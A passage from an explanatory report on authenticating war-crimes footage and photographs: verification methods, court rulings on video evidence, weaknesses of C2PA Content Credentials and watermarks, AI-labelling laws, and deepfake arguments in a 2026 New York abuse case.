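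By June 2025 people had used the app to make more than 85,000 recordings, and its staff had sent 104 dossiers to investigators. In 2022 two courts in Kharkiv, Ukraine, heard four compensation cases involving footage from the app. App footage also contributed to a complaint in Britain about the use of JCB construction machines to demolish Palestinian communities. The Congolese case is the only criminal conviction on the association's tenth-anniversary list. Nobody seems to have measured whether courts accept the app's footage more often than ordinary phone video, or give it more weight.

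The work also takes a lot of time. Reviewers have spent more than 55,000 hours on the footage, or about 39 minutes per recording, and the organisation has run more than 900 training sessions.

### Rebuilding a video's history

Most footage will never pass through such an app, so investigators have to reconstruct where it came from. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released guidance on this, the Berkeley Protocol, in 2020 and a final version in 2022. Its six phases are online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis (Fortuna, 2025, *Berkeley Protocol*).

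An investigator looking into the shelling of a market would first search for videos of it and record her search terms, because a defence lawyer may later ask what she didn't look for. She then quickly assesses whether each video is relevant and whether she can collect it safely. For each video she keeps, she saves the file, its web address, the surrounding page, the uploader's profile and the time of the download, and computes the file's hash value. She stores that copy untouched and works on a duplicate.

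An investigator saves a video of shelling before verifying it in detail, because the post may disappear while she is still checking it. To verify the video, she examines its source, the file and the scene it shows. Finally, she combines it with other evidence to work out, for example, which unit fired the shells. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* warns that investigators cannot rely on material to establish facts if they collected or preserved it by unsound methods.

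Her chain of custody begins only when she downloads the video, so she has to judge it mainly by what it shows, as with Jenkinson's letter from the attic.

### Locating and dating a video from Sana'a

On 7 May 2018 the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen bombed the Office of the Presidency in Sana'a. A video posted on Twitter within hours shows people on a wrecked street trying to pull a young casualty from the rubble. After about 22 seconds, a second explosion fills the picture with smoke. The video later jumps to footage that appears to come from before that explosion, so somebody had joined two segments. Nobody knew who had filmed them, and Twitter had removed the metadata.

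Lawyers and researchers used this real video in a mock English war crimes case, which Minogue, Allen and colleagues describe in *Putting Principles into Practice*. In the fictional dispute, the pilot said he had struck at 7 a.m., when no civilians were there, while the prosecution said it was about 10.30. An expert report, based on a real analysis of the video, placed it on Tahrir Street and supported the prosecution's time.

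An analyst starts by working out where the footage was filmed, a step known as geolocation. She notes fixed features, such as the order of the buildings, the shape of a roof or the angle between two streets, and looks for the same arrangement in satellite images and other photographs. A single match proves little, since many cities have a white building beside a minaret, but several features in the same positions are much less likely to be a coincidence.

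Once she knows which way the street runs, she can use shadows to estimate the time. The length of a shadow is the height of the object divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. In Sana'a on 7 May, the sun is about 18 degrees up at 7 a.m., so a man 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow about 5 metres long. At 10.30 the sun is about 68 degrees up, and his shadow is less than 70 centimetres long. She can decide between the two accounts with even a rough measurement. The shadow would be just as short at 1.30 p.m., but it would point east instead of west.

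Shadows are a poor guide to the date, because the sun follows almost the same path over Sana'a in early August as in early May. To date the video, the expert needed other evidence, such as shorter clips on Twitter and a post with a photograph announcing an airstrike as it happened. Such posts count as separate evidence only if different people took the footage or photographs, so copies of the same video count only once.

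### How an English judge responded

The Global Legal Action Network, a group of human rights lawyers, and the investigative organisation Bellingcat held the mock hearing in February 2021. Joanna Korner, then an English judge and now a judge at the International Criminal Court, had to decide whether a jury could see the video. The defence objected that it was an edited copy by an unknown maker, and that the uploader was hostile to the coalition. The defence also argued that a search engine's ranking might have hidden evidence in the pilot's favour.

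Korner admitted the video. She acknowledged its weaknesses but relied on the expert's findings, the other posts, a doctor's account of treating casualties, the damage visible in the footage and the pilot's admission that he had taken part in an attack that day. She also thought the quick upload left too little time for a sophisticated fake. She excluded the voices in the video because they might prejudice the jury more than they helped it.

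Her point about time no longer works, because anyone can now generate a convincing street scene in minutes. A quick upload is therefore weak evidence that a video is genuine. Her other reasons hold up better, since a person who fakes a video still has to explain the patients in the hospital and the damage to the street.

The prosecution helped its case by using the video only to show the time, the clear sky, the state of the street and the presence of civilians. It accepted that somebody might have cut parts out. That concession could matter a great deal in a real trial. Korner noted that the uploader might have removed soldiers from the footage, and their presence would have supported the pilot's claim that he was attacking a military target.

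The hearing was a fairly gentle test of the method, which the organisers had developed themselves. A Bellingcat analyst played the expert. The organisers also invented the doctor and the pilot's admission, because a court would be unlikely to admit such a video without other evidence of the attack. Neither side spent much time on who had held the file between its download and the hearing.

### The Al-Werfalli warrants and later rulings

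The ICC relied on execution videos when it sought the arrest of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in Libya's Al-Saiqa Brigade. The ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) accuses him of responsibility for 33 killings in seven incidents. The judges described each incident from video and gave the date the video was posted. The video of the last incident shows Al-Werfalli reading from a document and commanding gunmen who shoot hooded prisoners, killing 20.

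Besides the videos, the judges had witness interviews, internal orders, posts by the brigade's media centre and reports by outside organisations. They needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect had committed the crimes, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Opinio Juris' *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017) noted that it was unclear whether the brigade or somebody else had posted the videos. A commander would find it harder to disown a video posted by his own side's media office than one posted by an enemy.

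A second warrant in July 2018 concerned the shooting of ten people outside a Benghazi mosque. This time the judges noted an expert report that found no trace of forgery or manipulation. Al-Werfalli died before appearing in court, so his lawyers never challenged any of the footage at a trial.

In 2024, in the *Al Hassan* case on crimes in Timbuktu, Mali, the ICC found some of the prosecution's videos reliable even though the prosecution had not formally authenticated them and the defence challenged them. A witness and a geolocation expert had identified the same likely locations, another expert had examined the metadata, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. A year later, in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, the court refused to attribute Facebook messages to an account's owner without further proof of who had sent them.

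The European Court of Human Rights also expected a party disputing evidence to do more than raise a suspicion. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2022), Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. The judges accepted an explanation for the difference and said that Russia's mention of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing fabrication.

Lawyers still find it hard to predict what the ICC will accept. The court usually lets both sides submit their evidence and considers admissibility only in the final judgment, so lawyers may wait years to learn whether the judges accepted a video. The 12 judges interviewed by McDermott and colleagues also disagreed about when a party must prove that a video it relies on is real. One said always, while another thought this would waste time when nobody disputed the video. Only one of the 12 wanted new rules on admissibility.

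*Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* (Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht) describes a mock trial from September 2023 built around a real video of a Yemen airstrike. The mock jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert. They were reluctant to rely on it because its maker was not there to testify, which is a different worry from those discussed in most articles about deepfakes. Since the video was genuine, the exercise could not show whether the jurors' own judgment or the expert's credibility would have protected them against a fake.

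### The danger to people who film

The judges, like the jurors, wanted to know the source, which one judge called "the first port of call". But the data that makes a video persuasive also shows where the person filming stood, often to within a few metres. If the coordinates point to a kitchen window, a militia may not need a name to find that person. Withholding their identity from the public is little protection if the defendant receives the full file and still has armed friends in the area.

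The eyeWitness app allows anonymous, encrypted uploads, according to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice*. Opinio Juris' *New app facilitates evidence collection for atrocity crimes* (2015) reported that users can also delete the app and its contents in an emergency. A person approaching a checkpoint may have good reason to do so, but would lose any footage not yet uploaded. When footage is uploaded anonymously, the court has nobody to question about what happened outside the frame.

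Few witnesses have the eyeWitness app. It runs only on Android phones, and people near an attack tend to use the camera and messaging services they already know. The app received about 13,641 submissions in 2024, according to eyeWitness' *Trustees’ report* (2024). Phones that record a signed history of each picture may be too expensive for people in many war zones. One ICC judge contrasted Ukraine, where footage arrives daily, with Sudan, where many people lack electricity. Courts that come to expect video may therefore neglect the poorest victims and crimes that outsiders rarely get to film, such as torture in detention.

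Social media companies control much of the remaining evidence, a problem that D'Alessandra and Sutherland (2021) discuss. The companies' rules against graphic violence can lead them to remove the footage a prosecutor most needs. If an investigator has saved the video but not the page, the investigator also loses the uploader's earlier posts, the comments and the visible posting time when the company deletes them. The company may still hold some of these records, but a court has to obtain them. In the mock case, the original post was still online, yet the defence never asked for Twitter's data.

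Large collections also raise a fairness problem. One judge imagined an organisation sending prosecutors 1,000 of its 15,000 videos, and the defence asking to see the rest. Those videos might help the accused, but a small defence team could not watch them all.

### Investigating AI-made war footage

Investigators now have to consider that a video may be entirely synthetic, or that someone may have added false sound to real footage. Just Security's *Truth Trust and AI* warns about such mixtures. Matching a street to a satellite image would not authenticate an explosion or a voice giving an order, because someone could have used AI to add either one to real footage of the street.

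The source therefore matters more than it did in the Sana'a exercise, where the expert said the source's credibility had not affected his view of the video. Minogue and colleagues add that he should have taken a different approach if the source had been known for making deepfakes or if the first copy had come from a new account. They cite a staged video that fooled people who had overlooked this warning sign. Investigators can also look for evidence outside the poster's control, such as a satellite image of the crater, hospital records or footage shot from another angle by an unconnected person.

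Starling Lab's *Training British Barristers in Interrogating Authenticated Digital Evidence* (2025) describes a July 2025 exercise in which British barristers practised questioning an expert about evidence of a fictional airstrike in Yemen. The evidence included a video with a signed history in the C2PA format. The history held one signed record from the camera and a later one in which an investigative group stated that it had verified the video. The barristers spent much of their time on how easily people can remove such records and how hard it is to get a signing certificate. The expert, who worked for Starling Lab, found the evidence consistent but "somewhat circular", because each online item helped to support the others.

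Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) report that specialists are already considering new protocols and developing tools for synthetic media in international cases. The ICC judges were fairly calm about the threat. Nine of the 12 had heard of deepfakes before the study, and they did not expect an unsupported claim of fakery to succeed. Two of the other three first learned the term from the researchers' paperwork. When one judge described the dangers, the interviewers replied that convincingly faking the kind of video seen in these trials would be rather difficult, especially if experts examined it. The last interview took place in March 2025, and video generators have improved since then, so that reassurance is now much weaker.

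Jenkins and colleagues found no atrocity case in which a defendant dismissed real footage as a deepfake, though they expected the tactic to become more common. Hausknecht has found that defendants in national war crimes trials more often dispute what footage proves about their guilt than whether it is authentic.

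## Signed histories for images and video

The eyeWitness app can document a recording only while the file stays in the organisation's own system. Content Credentials are meant to do something similar for any image, video or audio file, using a signed history that travels with the file and that anyone can check. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began the work in 2021, and more than 300 had joined by September 2025.

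Cameras have long saved the date, place and settings in each file, but anyone can edit those details with ordinary software. Microsoft researchers first worked on signed histories to protect genuine news reports from tampering, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report by Microsoft staff (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). AI companies now use the same format to label pictures as synthetic. Unlike a photographer with a genuine picture, who wants its history to survive, someone passing off an AI picture as real wants to remove the history.

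### What the record contains

Engineers call a Content Credential a manifest. C2PA (2025) divides it into assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a statement about the file, such as "this camera created this picture" or "someone cropped it". Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists what happened to the file, starting with whether the signer created it or opened an existing one. The other contains a hash value, which ties the manifest to that file only.

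A camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in an assertion. It then hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. If someone repaints part of the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the assertion. They could replace that hash, but then the assertion would no longer match its own hash in the claim. If they also changed the claim, the signature would fail, and they could not make a new one without the camera's key.

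Someone who edits the file later may delete certain assertions, such as a location that could endanger the photographer, but cannot rewrite them. An assertion can also label the picture as made by an AI system.

### Certificates and trusted signers

A signature is not much use unless people know whose key made it, because anyone can create a key and label it "Leica". The standard relies on certificates, in which an outside company called a certification authority states that a key belongs to a particular product. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that they have reached the right site. C2PA keeps a list of trusted authorities, and checking tools look for a certificate from one of them.

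To get a certificate, a manufacturer has to enter its camera or software in C2PA's conformance programme, which started in 2025. The certificate records how much scrutiny the product received. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) say that approval depends largely on what manufacturers report about their own products and that nobody examines the source code, which would make approval closer to a manufacturer's assurance than to an independent test.

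Since version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, the core record has identified devices and programs, not people. A credential might show which model of camera signed a picture but not who was holding it. A newspaper or photographer can add a name through an extension. C2PA's *FAQs* give privacy as the reason for the omission, but without a name, a reader has nobody to ask about the picture.

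A checking tool separately checks whether the finished record is properly constructed, whether the signature and hashes match, whether the signer's certificate leads back to the trusted list, and whether the record belongs to this file. A picture signed by an unknown program could pass every check except the trusted-list check.

### One photograph from camera to social platform

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Her camera supports the standard, so it records that it created the picture, adds its model and the time, and signs the record. It can sign offline because the key is inside the camera, but it needs an internet connection to get a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the file existed at a certain moment. She can add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired.

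She then crops and brightens the picture in a program that also supports the standard. The program checks the camera's record and lists the camera's version as the "parent" of the new one. It adds the two edits to the history, computes a hash of the new picture and signs again. If she pasted in part of a second photograph, the program would list that too. Such a history would have shown both frames that Brian Walski combined in Iraq, unless he had used a program that didn't support the standard or had removed the record.

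Her editor can check the final picture but cannot repeat the check on the original, because the final file does not contain the original's pixels. The editor has to rely on the program's note that the first check succeeded. A careful newspaper would therefore also keep the camera's file, which World Press Photo asks its finalists to provide.

The history would have a gap, like a missing signature in a police evidence log, if she had cropped the picture in a program that does not support the standard. The old hash would no longer match, and the program might delete the record. She could then open the cropped picture in a program that does support the standard and start a new record. According to C2PA's explainer, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop. That overstates what the signer can vouch for, because the new program received only the cropped picture.

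The newspaper then needs a smaller version of the picture for its website. If its publishing system supports the standard, it adds the resizing to the history and signs again. If not, the newsroom still has the history, but readers get the picture without it.

Finally, a reader posts the picture on a social network, which makes compressed copies in several sizes. These copies usually have no record at all. The picture looks the same, but nobody who sees it there can tell that it once had a signed history going back to the camera.

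### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential from a trusted signer proves that the holder of a certified key signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the parts of the file that the hash covers. It does not prove that the statements are true or that the street really flooded.

A camera pointed at a sharp screen will correctly record that it took a photograph, even if the screen shows an AI-generated flood. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect this by checking whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat image. That check would not catch a staged scene or a false caption.

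The older methods described so far each have a rough equivalent in a Content Credential.

| Part of the credential | Older equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The seal on an evidence bag | Anyone can remove the whole credential and leave an ordinary-looking picture |
| Certificate and trusted list | A register of whose seal is whose | It identifies a product, and often no person |
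| History of edits and earlier versions | A custody log | It records changes to the file, but not everyone who held or copied it |
| Statement that a camera took the picture | A sworn witness | Nobody can cross-examine a camera or punish it for lying |

A credential adds little to pictorial testimony, because a witness who saw the scene still has to say that the picture shows it accurately. It is more useful under the silent witness theory, where a party has to show that a reliable process made the picture. But then the court needs to know whether that model of camera can sign an image it did not capture.

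### Watermarks and fingerprints

C2PA has a partial remedy for when platforms remove the record. The signer keeps a copy in an online store and links it to the picture in a way that survives compression.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that a program can read but people do not notice. It does not have room for a full history, but it can hold a reference number. If the newspaper had watermarked the flood picture, someone who found it on a social network could read the number and look up the signed record.

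Fingerprinting does not require changing the picture. A program computes the fingerprint from the general appearance of the image, so a slightly smaller or more compressed copy should give nearly the same fingerprint. Someone checking an image then searches a database for similar fingerprints. The ARCHANGEL researchers used the same idea for archive video.

After finding the record, the checker still has to compare its hash with the file. If the platform removed the record but left the picture alone, the hash will match and the recovered history is as good as the original. The hash won't match if the platform compressed the picture. The checker then knows that this picture probably came from the recorded one, but not whether compression was the only change. Someone has to compare the two by eye, which is possible if the record includes a small copy of the original.

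Young and colleagues worked through how a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint could agree or conflict after various attacks and errors. Of the 60 possible combinations of results, only 20 justified high confidence. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of real pictures that a checker could be confident about may not be a third. The researchers also assumed good conditions, in which a secure online service had made the picture and added the signed record, watermark and fingerprint. In all 20 cases, the confidence came from a signed record whose hash matched the file, and a watermark or fingerprint alone was not enough.

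Attackers can also remove or forge watermarks. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed them almost perfectly with little loss of quality. If the public can use the reading tool, an attacker can keep changing a picture until the tool no longer finds the watermark. A forger can add a watermark to a picture that should not have one, for instance to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Fingerprints are harder to remove because the file contains nothing to delete, but two different pictures can produce similar ones. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for investigators who can check each match, but not for public labels.

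An attacker can mislead people with an accurate record. Suppose someone wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a police officer hitting a protester. They use an AI editing program to redraw a small patch of sky, then post the result. The program accurately records that AI changed the picture, and a platform that shows only an "AI" label makes the whole scene look invented. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which area changed, along with a small copy of the original. This would help viewers who check those details, but most will see only the label.

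### Tests on social platforms

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it contained a Content Credential. Reporters posted it to eight large social platforms with the default settings. The Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that people had to click to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

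Several of those platforms belong to companies that help run C2PA, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. One video is a very small sample, and a platform might treat other clips differently. But when every platform removes the record, the cause is probably how they process uploads rather than chance.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran broader audits in October 2025 and March 2026. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that in the second audit, every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the AI content than before, and Google was adding C2PA records to its output more consistently. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, but that the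 same audit showed significant gaps on many platforms.

These audits measured labels rather than signed histories. A platform can read a file's history, add its own label and then discard the history, leaving viewers unable to check the label against it. The audits also did not measure whether viewers noticed or believed the labels.

Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's decisions about posts, was concerned by reports that Meta used the standard inconsistently, even for pictures from its own AI tools. Lapses with its own pictures are harder to excuse than overlooking another company's mark, because Meta controls both the program that makes the picture and the platform that displays it.

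A picture editor who receives a signed file directly from a photographer can check it before it reaches any platform. The Washington Post wrote that the system is "effectively useless" if platforms do not support it, which is true for someone scrolling through a feed but too strong for everyone else. The SalamPix fakes reached German magazines through a chain of agencies. If the first agency had been required to keep a signed camera file, the later ones could have asked for it.

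### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures with Content Credentials. The service was mainly for media organisations and others who needed a high level of trust. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw and used the camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

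Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued and told users that the credentials could no longer prove provenance, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the proof attached to their pictures. Reuters had made a similar choice about Adnan Hajj's photographs in 2006.

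C2PA's FAQs say that faking a credential would require breaking today's cryptography, which nobody can do. Horshack did not have to break it, because the camera itself signed the false picture.

Withdrawing the certificates did not fully solve the problem either, because a checking tool must check whether a certificate is still valid. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other sites kept accepting the false images. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the withdrawal to November 2025, found months later that Adobe's tool still showed the signature on Horshack's image as valid. Another tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been withdrawn.

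### Other weaknesses in the standard

The team behind these tests included university researchers, an employee of the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics company Hacker Factor. They studied versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, the last of which came out in April 2026.

Their most serious finding is that tools do not have to check whether a certificate is still valid. C2PA left the check optional to protect privacy, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. The researchers point out that downloading a full list of withdrawn certificates would reveal much less, but the specification forbids this.

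Researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed picture, and the checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. The signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. This matters most when the dispute is about when a picture was taken. For example, a genuine picture of a flood is misleading if a false date makes it appear to show a different year's flood.

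In another test, they changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location outside the part of the file that the hash covers so that users can remove it for privacy, but this also lets someone replace it with a false one. One approved tool displayed the false location. A reader who sees a valid signature beside a map would naturally assume that the signature covers the location too.

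Some signed histories also stop passing verification as they age. A picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months. C2PA recommends adding trusted timestamps and proof that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, which can keep a signed history valid after the certificate expires. But somebody has to add them in time, and an archive that receives the picture ten years later would be too late to do so.

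Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that the C2PA standard achieves none of its security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. In a milder notice, UMBC, the university where most of them work, says that C2PA makes tampering with the statements detectable, but that this is not enough to verify where a picture came from. The milder view seems fairer to the evidence, since the tests mostly exploited dates, locations and cancelled certificates that the signature did not properly protect. An editor who knows the photographer can still get some value from a credential, but a stranger who has only the credential should be much more careful.

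Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, agree about part of the problem. They say an ordinary camera working offline cannot provide high confidence, because the person holding it has time to attack its software and extract its key. They want manufacturers to put the key in a separate protected chip. Version 2.3 of the standard, from around the start of 2026, allows certificates to show how secure a device is, but checking tools still have to make this clear to people who just want to know whether the picture is real.

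### Who uses Content Credentials

Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to support the standard, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Canon, Nikon and Sony have since added it to some models, and Google has put it in its Pixel 10 phones. In December 2026 Sony's service for individual photographers still covered only photographs, not video. Most people already own a camera or phone, so even if every new model had the feature, it would take years to reach most pictures.

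AI companies can adopt the standard faster because they control the servers that make the pictures. OpenAI and Google both added hidden data to the output of their video generators, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). But The Washington Post found that a version of Sora for software developers added neither the credential nor the visible logo.

News organisations have been shifting their aim from spotting fakes to proving that real footage is real. *AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine* (Kodera, 2026), a Japanese report on a Tokyo meeting about provenance, describes this change at Ukraine's public broadcaster. It also notes that Japanese television cannot carry the provenance record in its broadcast signal. A viewer who films the screen gets a picture without the broadcaster's provenance record.

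In October 2026 the British government said it was trying out Content Credentials on some of its own material (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). Official pictures are a sensible place to start, since the public usually wants to know only whether the government really released them, which a signature can prove. But for Kensington Palace's edited photograph of the Princess of Wales, a complete editing history would have been more useful than a signature, because nobody doubted that the photograph came from the palace.

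There is much less sign of use in libraries and archives. The Norwegian company Fotoware added support for the standard to its image-management software in September 2026, according to *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) on blooloop, a news site for museums and other attractions. The launch does not show that any museum is using the feature. Archives have reason to hesitate, because their custody records must last much longer than a certificate.

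The specification is free to use, and the record adds little data to most files. Manufacturers still have to pay for certificates, protect their keys and get their products approved. The bigger obstacle is that every program that handles a file has to support the standard, because one that does not can break the history.

### Laws in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that computers can recognise it as artificial. The rule has covered new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies do not have to mark material already in circulation before 2 August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus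 on AI* explains. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes also have to disclose it.

The Commission published a code of practice, drawn up by independent experts, on 10 June 2026. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes its aims. Companies can choose whether to sign up to the code, but the legal duty binds them either way. Those that sign up agree to combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Content Credentials can supply the signed metadata. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

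California's AI Transparency Act goes further because it also covers platforms and cameras. Young and colleagues describe the law as it stood in January 2026, when lawmakers were still considering amendments. At that point, its duties were due to start in stages:

- From August 2026, AI companies have to put a hidden mark in their output, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public tool for detecting it.
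- From January 2027, large platforms have to look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, let users inspect it, and keep it where technically feasible.
- From January 2028, manufacturers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state have to let users add provenance data to what they record.

The duty on platforms addresses the problem the Washington Post found, since a credential doesn't help if every platform removes it. The duty's effect will depend on what a platform can call technically infeasible. A platform that has to compress a video can still sign the new version and record the change, as the newspaper's publishing system did with the flood picture.

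The duty on AI companies is harder to enforce against people who intend to deceive. Under the law, marks should be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is feasible. Young and colleagues object that no current method meets this description. Microsoft has an obvious interest in modest rules, but published attacks on watermarks support the objection. Someone who runs an AI model on their own computer can also leave the mark out. The marks will mostly identify pictures from people who did not mean to deceive, which is still useful when those pictures spread without their original captions.

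The researchers also worry that the duty on platforms could make things worse if platforms display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records. A viewer might then trust a false date because it appears in an official-looking panel.

### Genuine pictures without a signature

The most common objection to Content Credentials is that people will come to distrust everything without them, including genuine pictures taken on old phones. Arosha Bandara of the Open University described this to the Washington Post as a "potential dystopia", in which people must mistrust every picture until someone authenticates it.

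In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. It says that signing is optional and that it does not want to create two classes of media. It advises people to consider a picture's source and how it was made, not only whether it has a credential. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly says that a missing credential leaves a picture's origin unresolved.

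This is a good answer for now, but it may get weaker as more people adopt the standard. Suppose that 1,000 genuine photographs and 100 fakes are in circulation, and that none of the fakes has a valid credential. If only 50 of the genuine pictures are signed, about 9.5 per cent of the unsigned pictures are fake, compared with 9.1 per cent of all the pictures, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 900 of the genuine pictures are signed, half of the unsigned ones are fake. A viewer would then be right to be more suspicious of an unsigned picture, even though the picture itself hasn't changed.

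The people who took the remaining 100 genuine pictures would be distrusted. Some would have cheap phones, and others would have removed the record because it could identify them. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) reports a warning from the human rights group WITNESS that editing software could reveal a source who had once typed her name into its setup screen. C2PA cannot prevent this distrust just by saying it does not intend it.

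When platforms remove the records from signed pictures, viewers have no reason to think that an honest picture would normally have a credential. For now, this accidentally limits distrust of honest pictures that were never signed. If California's law makes platforms keep the records, that protection will shrink.

Young and colleagues say that people may grow more sceptical of unsigned pictures as signed ones become common. They add that people may then need other evidence to judge an unsigned picture, for example when a citizen has filmed human rights abuses. An editor or court could treat a missing credential as a reason to ask for the original file, find the photographer and compare the scene with other evidence. Those checks take longer than reading a signature, so an editor with hundreds of signed pictures to choose from may skip them.

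## Deepfake claims in court, 2023 to 2026

Hardly any recordings brought to court have a signed history, so judges have had to deal with deepfakes under the older rules of evidence. Almost anyone can now clone a voice or generate a fake video of someone. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could use recordings of his voice from their more than 30 years together to make a fake threatening message with free or inexpensive software. He thought any judge in the country would grant her a restraining order because of it.

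When fakes are easy to make, it is also easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In 2026 the highest courts of New York and Iowa decided what a party must prove when the other side suggests that a video might be a deepfake, and they reached very different results.

### The hacked camera in *Matter of M.S.*

In February 2022 officials in Erie County, New York, accused a mother and her live-in boyfriend of abusing her two children. The evidence was three short videos with timestamps from the summer of 2019, when her daughter was 14. They appeared to show the boyfriend sexually abusing the girl in the family's living room. The family court found that the boyfriend had abused the girl and that the mother had failed to protect her.

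The FBI had found the videos on the computer of a man in Syracuse, known in the case as B.W., while investigating people suspected of trading child pornography. B.W. told an agent that he had hacked into a home security camera, watched a lot of its footage and saved some of it.

B.W. never testified. The FBI agent, Martin Baranski, explained how he had found the videos, and a state police investigator said that the family's living room matched the one in them. Police had also found cameras in the house and objects like those in the videos. The mother had identified her boyfriend and daughter from still pictures. The daughter told interviewers that nobody had touched her, but the family court thought she seemed frightened and found her denial unconvincing.

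On 17 February 2026 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled 4 to 3 that the family court should not have admitted the videos. It dismissed the county's petitions against the mother. Wilson (2026) wrote for the majority in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* that the county had not shown that the videos were reliable.

The majority relied on the court's 1999 decision in *People v. Patterson*, which concerned a surveillance tape of a robbery in a grocery shop. The owner gave the tape to the police two weeks after the robbery but died before the trial. An officer testified that the tape accurately showed the shop's layout, and the court held that this was not enough to authenticate it.

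Wilson thought the evidence in Erie County was weaker still. B.W., who was facing prosecution, had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered, and he never explained what he had left out. About two and a half years passed before the FBI found the clips. Baranski told the county's lawyer that he had noticed no signs of tampering, but nobody asked whether he had looked for any or had been trained to find them.

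Wilson cited deepfakes as a reason to give less weight to the matching room, writing that most fabricated videos use real pictures of real people and places and change only what the forger wants to change. A familiar sofa is therefore weak evidence of what happened on it. The majority did not find that the videos were fake, and said that the likelihood of alteration was "beside the point" because the county had the burden of proof.

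The county could have done more. The record shows no attempt to get a statement from B.W., although he had spoken to the FBI voluntarily. Agents also had a digital copy of his computer, which an examiner could have searched for editing software or traces of the longer footage. The family court had the videos destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked for permission to appeal, so the judges who ruled in 2026 apparently had to rely on descriptions of them.

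### The dissents in *M.S.*

Judge Troutman, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in family court. The lawyers there had objected to the chain of custody and said someone might have heavily altered the videos. The theory that B.W. had invented the abuse came up only on appeal.

Judge Singas wrote in a separate dissent that, to fake the videos, B.W. would have had to create several scenes of abuse with the faces, bodies and voices of two strangers. He would also have had to include objects that the police later found in the boyfriend's locked bedroom, where there was no camera. In one video the girl rubs her arm, and the boyfriend asks whether that is where she "got her shot". The county proved that she had received two vaccinations shortly before the date on that video.

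Singas also argued that nobody could have made such videos by 2022. Research from the time described programs that could replace a person's face in real footage, but programs that generated entire scenes produced short or low-quality clips. Wilson cited news reports to argue that deepfake tools had been widely available since 2017. But those tools mainly swapped faces. A forger could have put the boyfriend's face on another man's body, but that would not explain the family's furniture, the objects from the locked room or the talk about the injection. The dissenters were much more convincing on whether these videos were deepfakes.

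A better reason to worry about B.W.'s cuts was that longer footage might have helped to show what the mother knew. The appeal was about her, and one clip shows her leaving the room a few minutes before the abuse begins. But the family court could have considered the missing footage when it decided what the clips proved about her, without excluding them.

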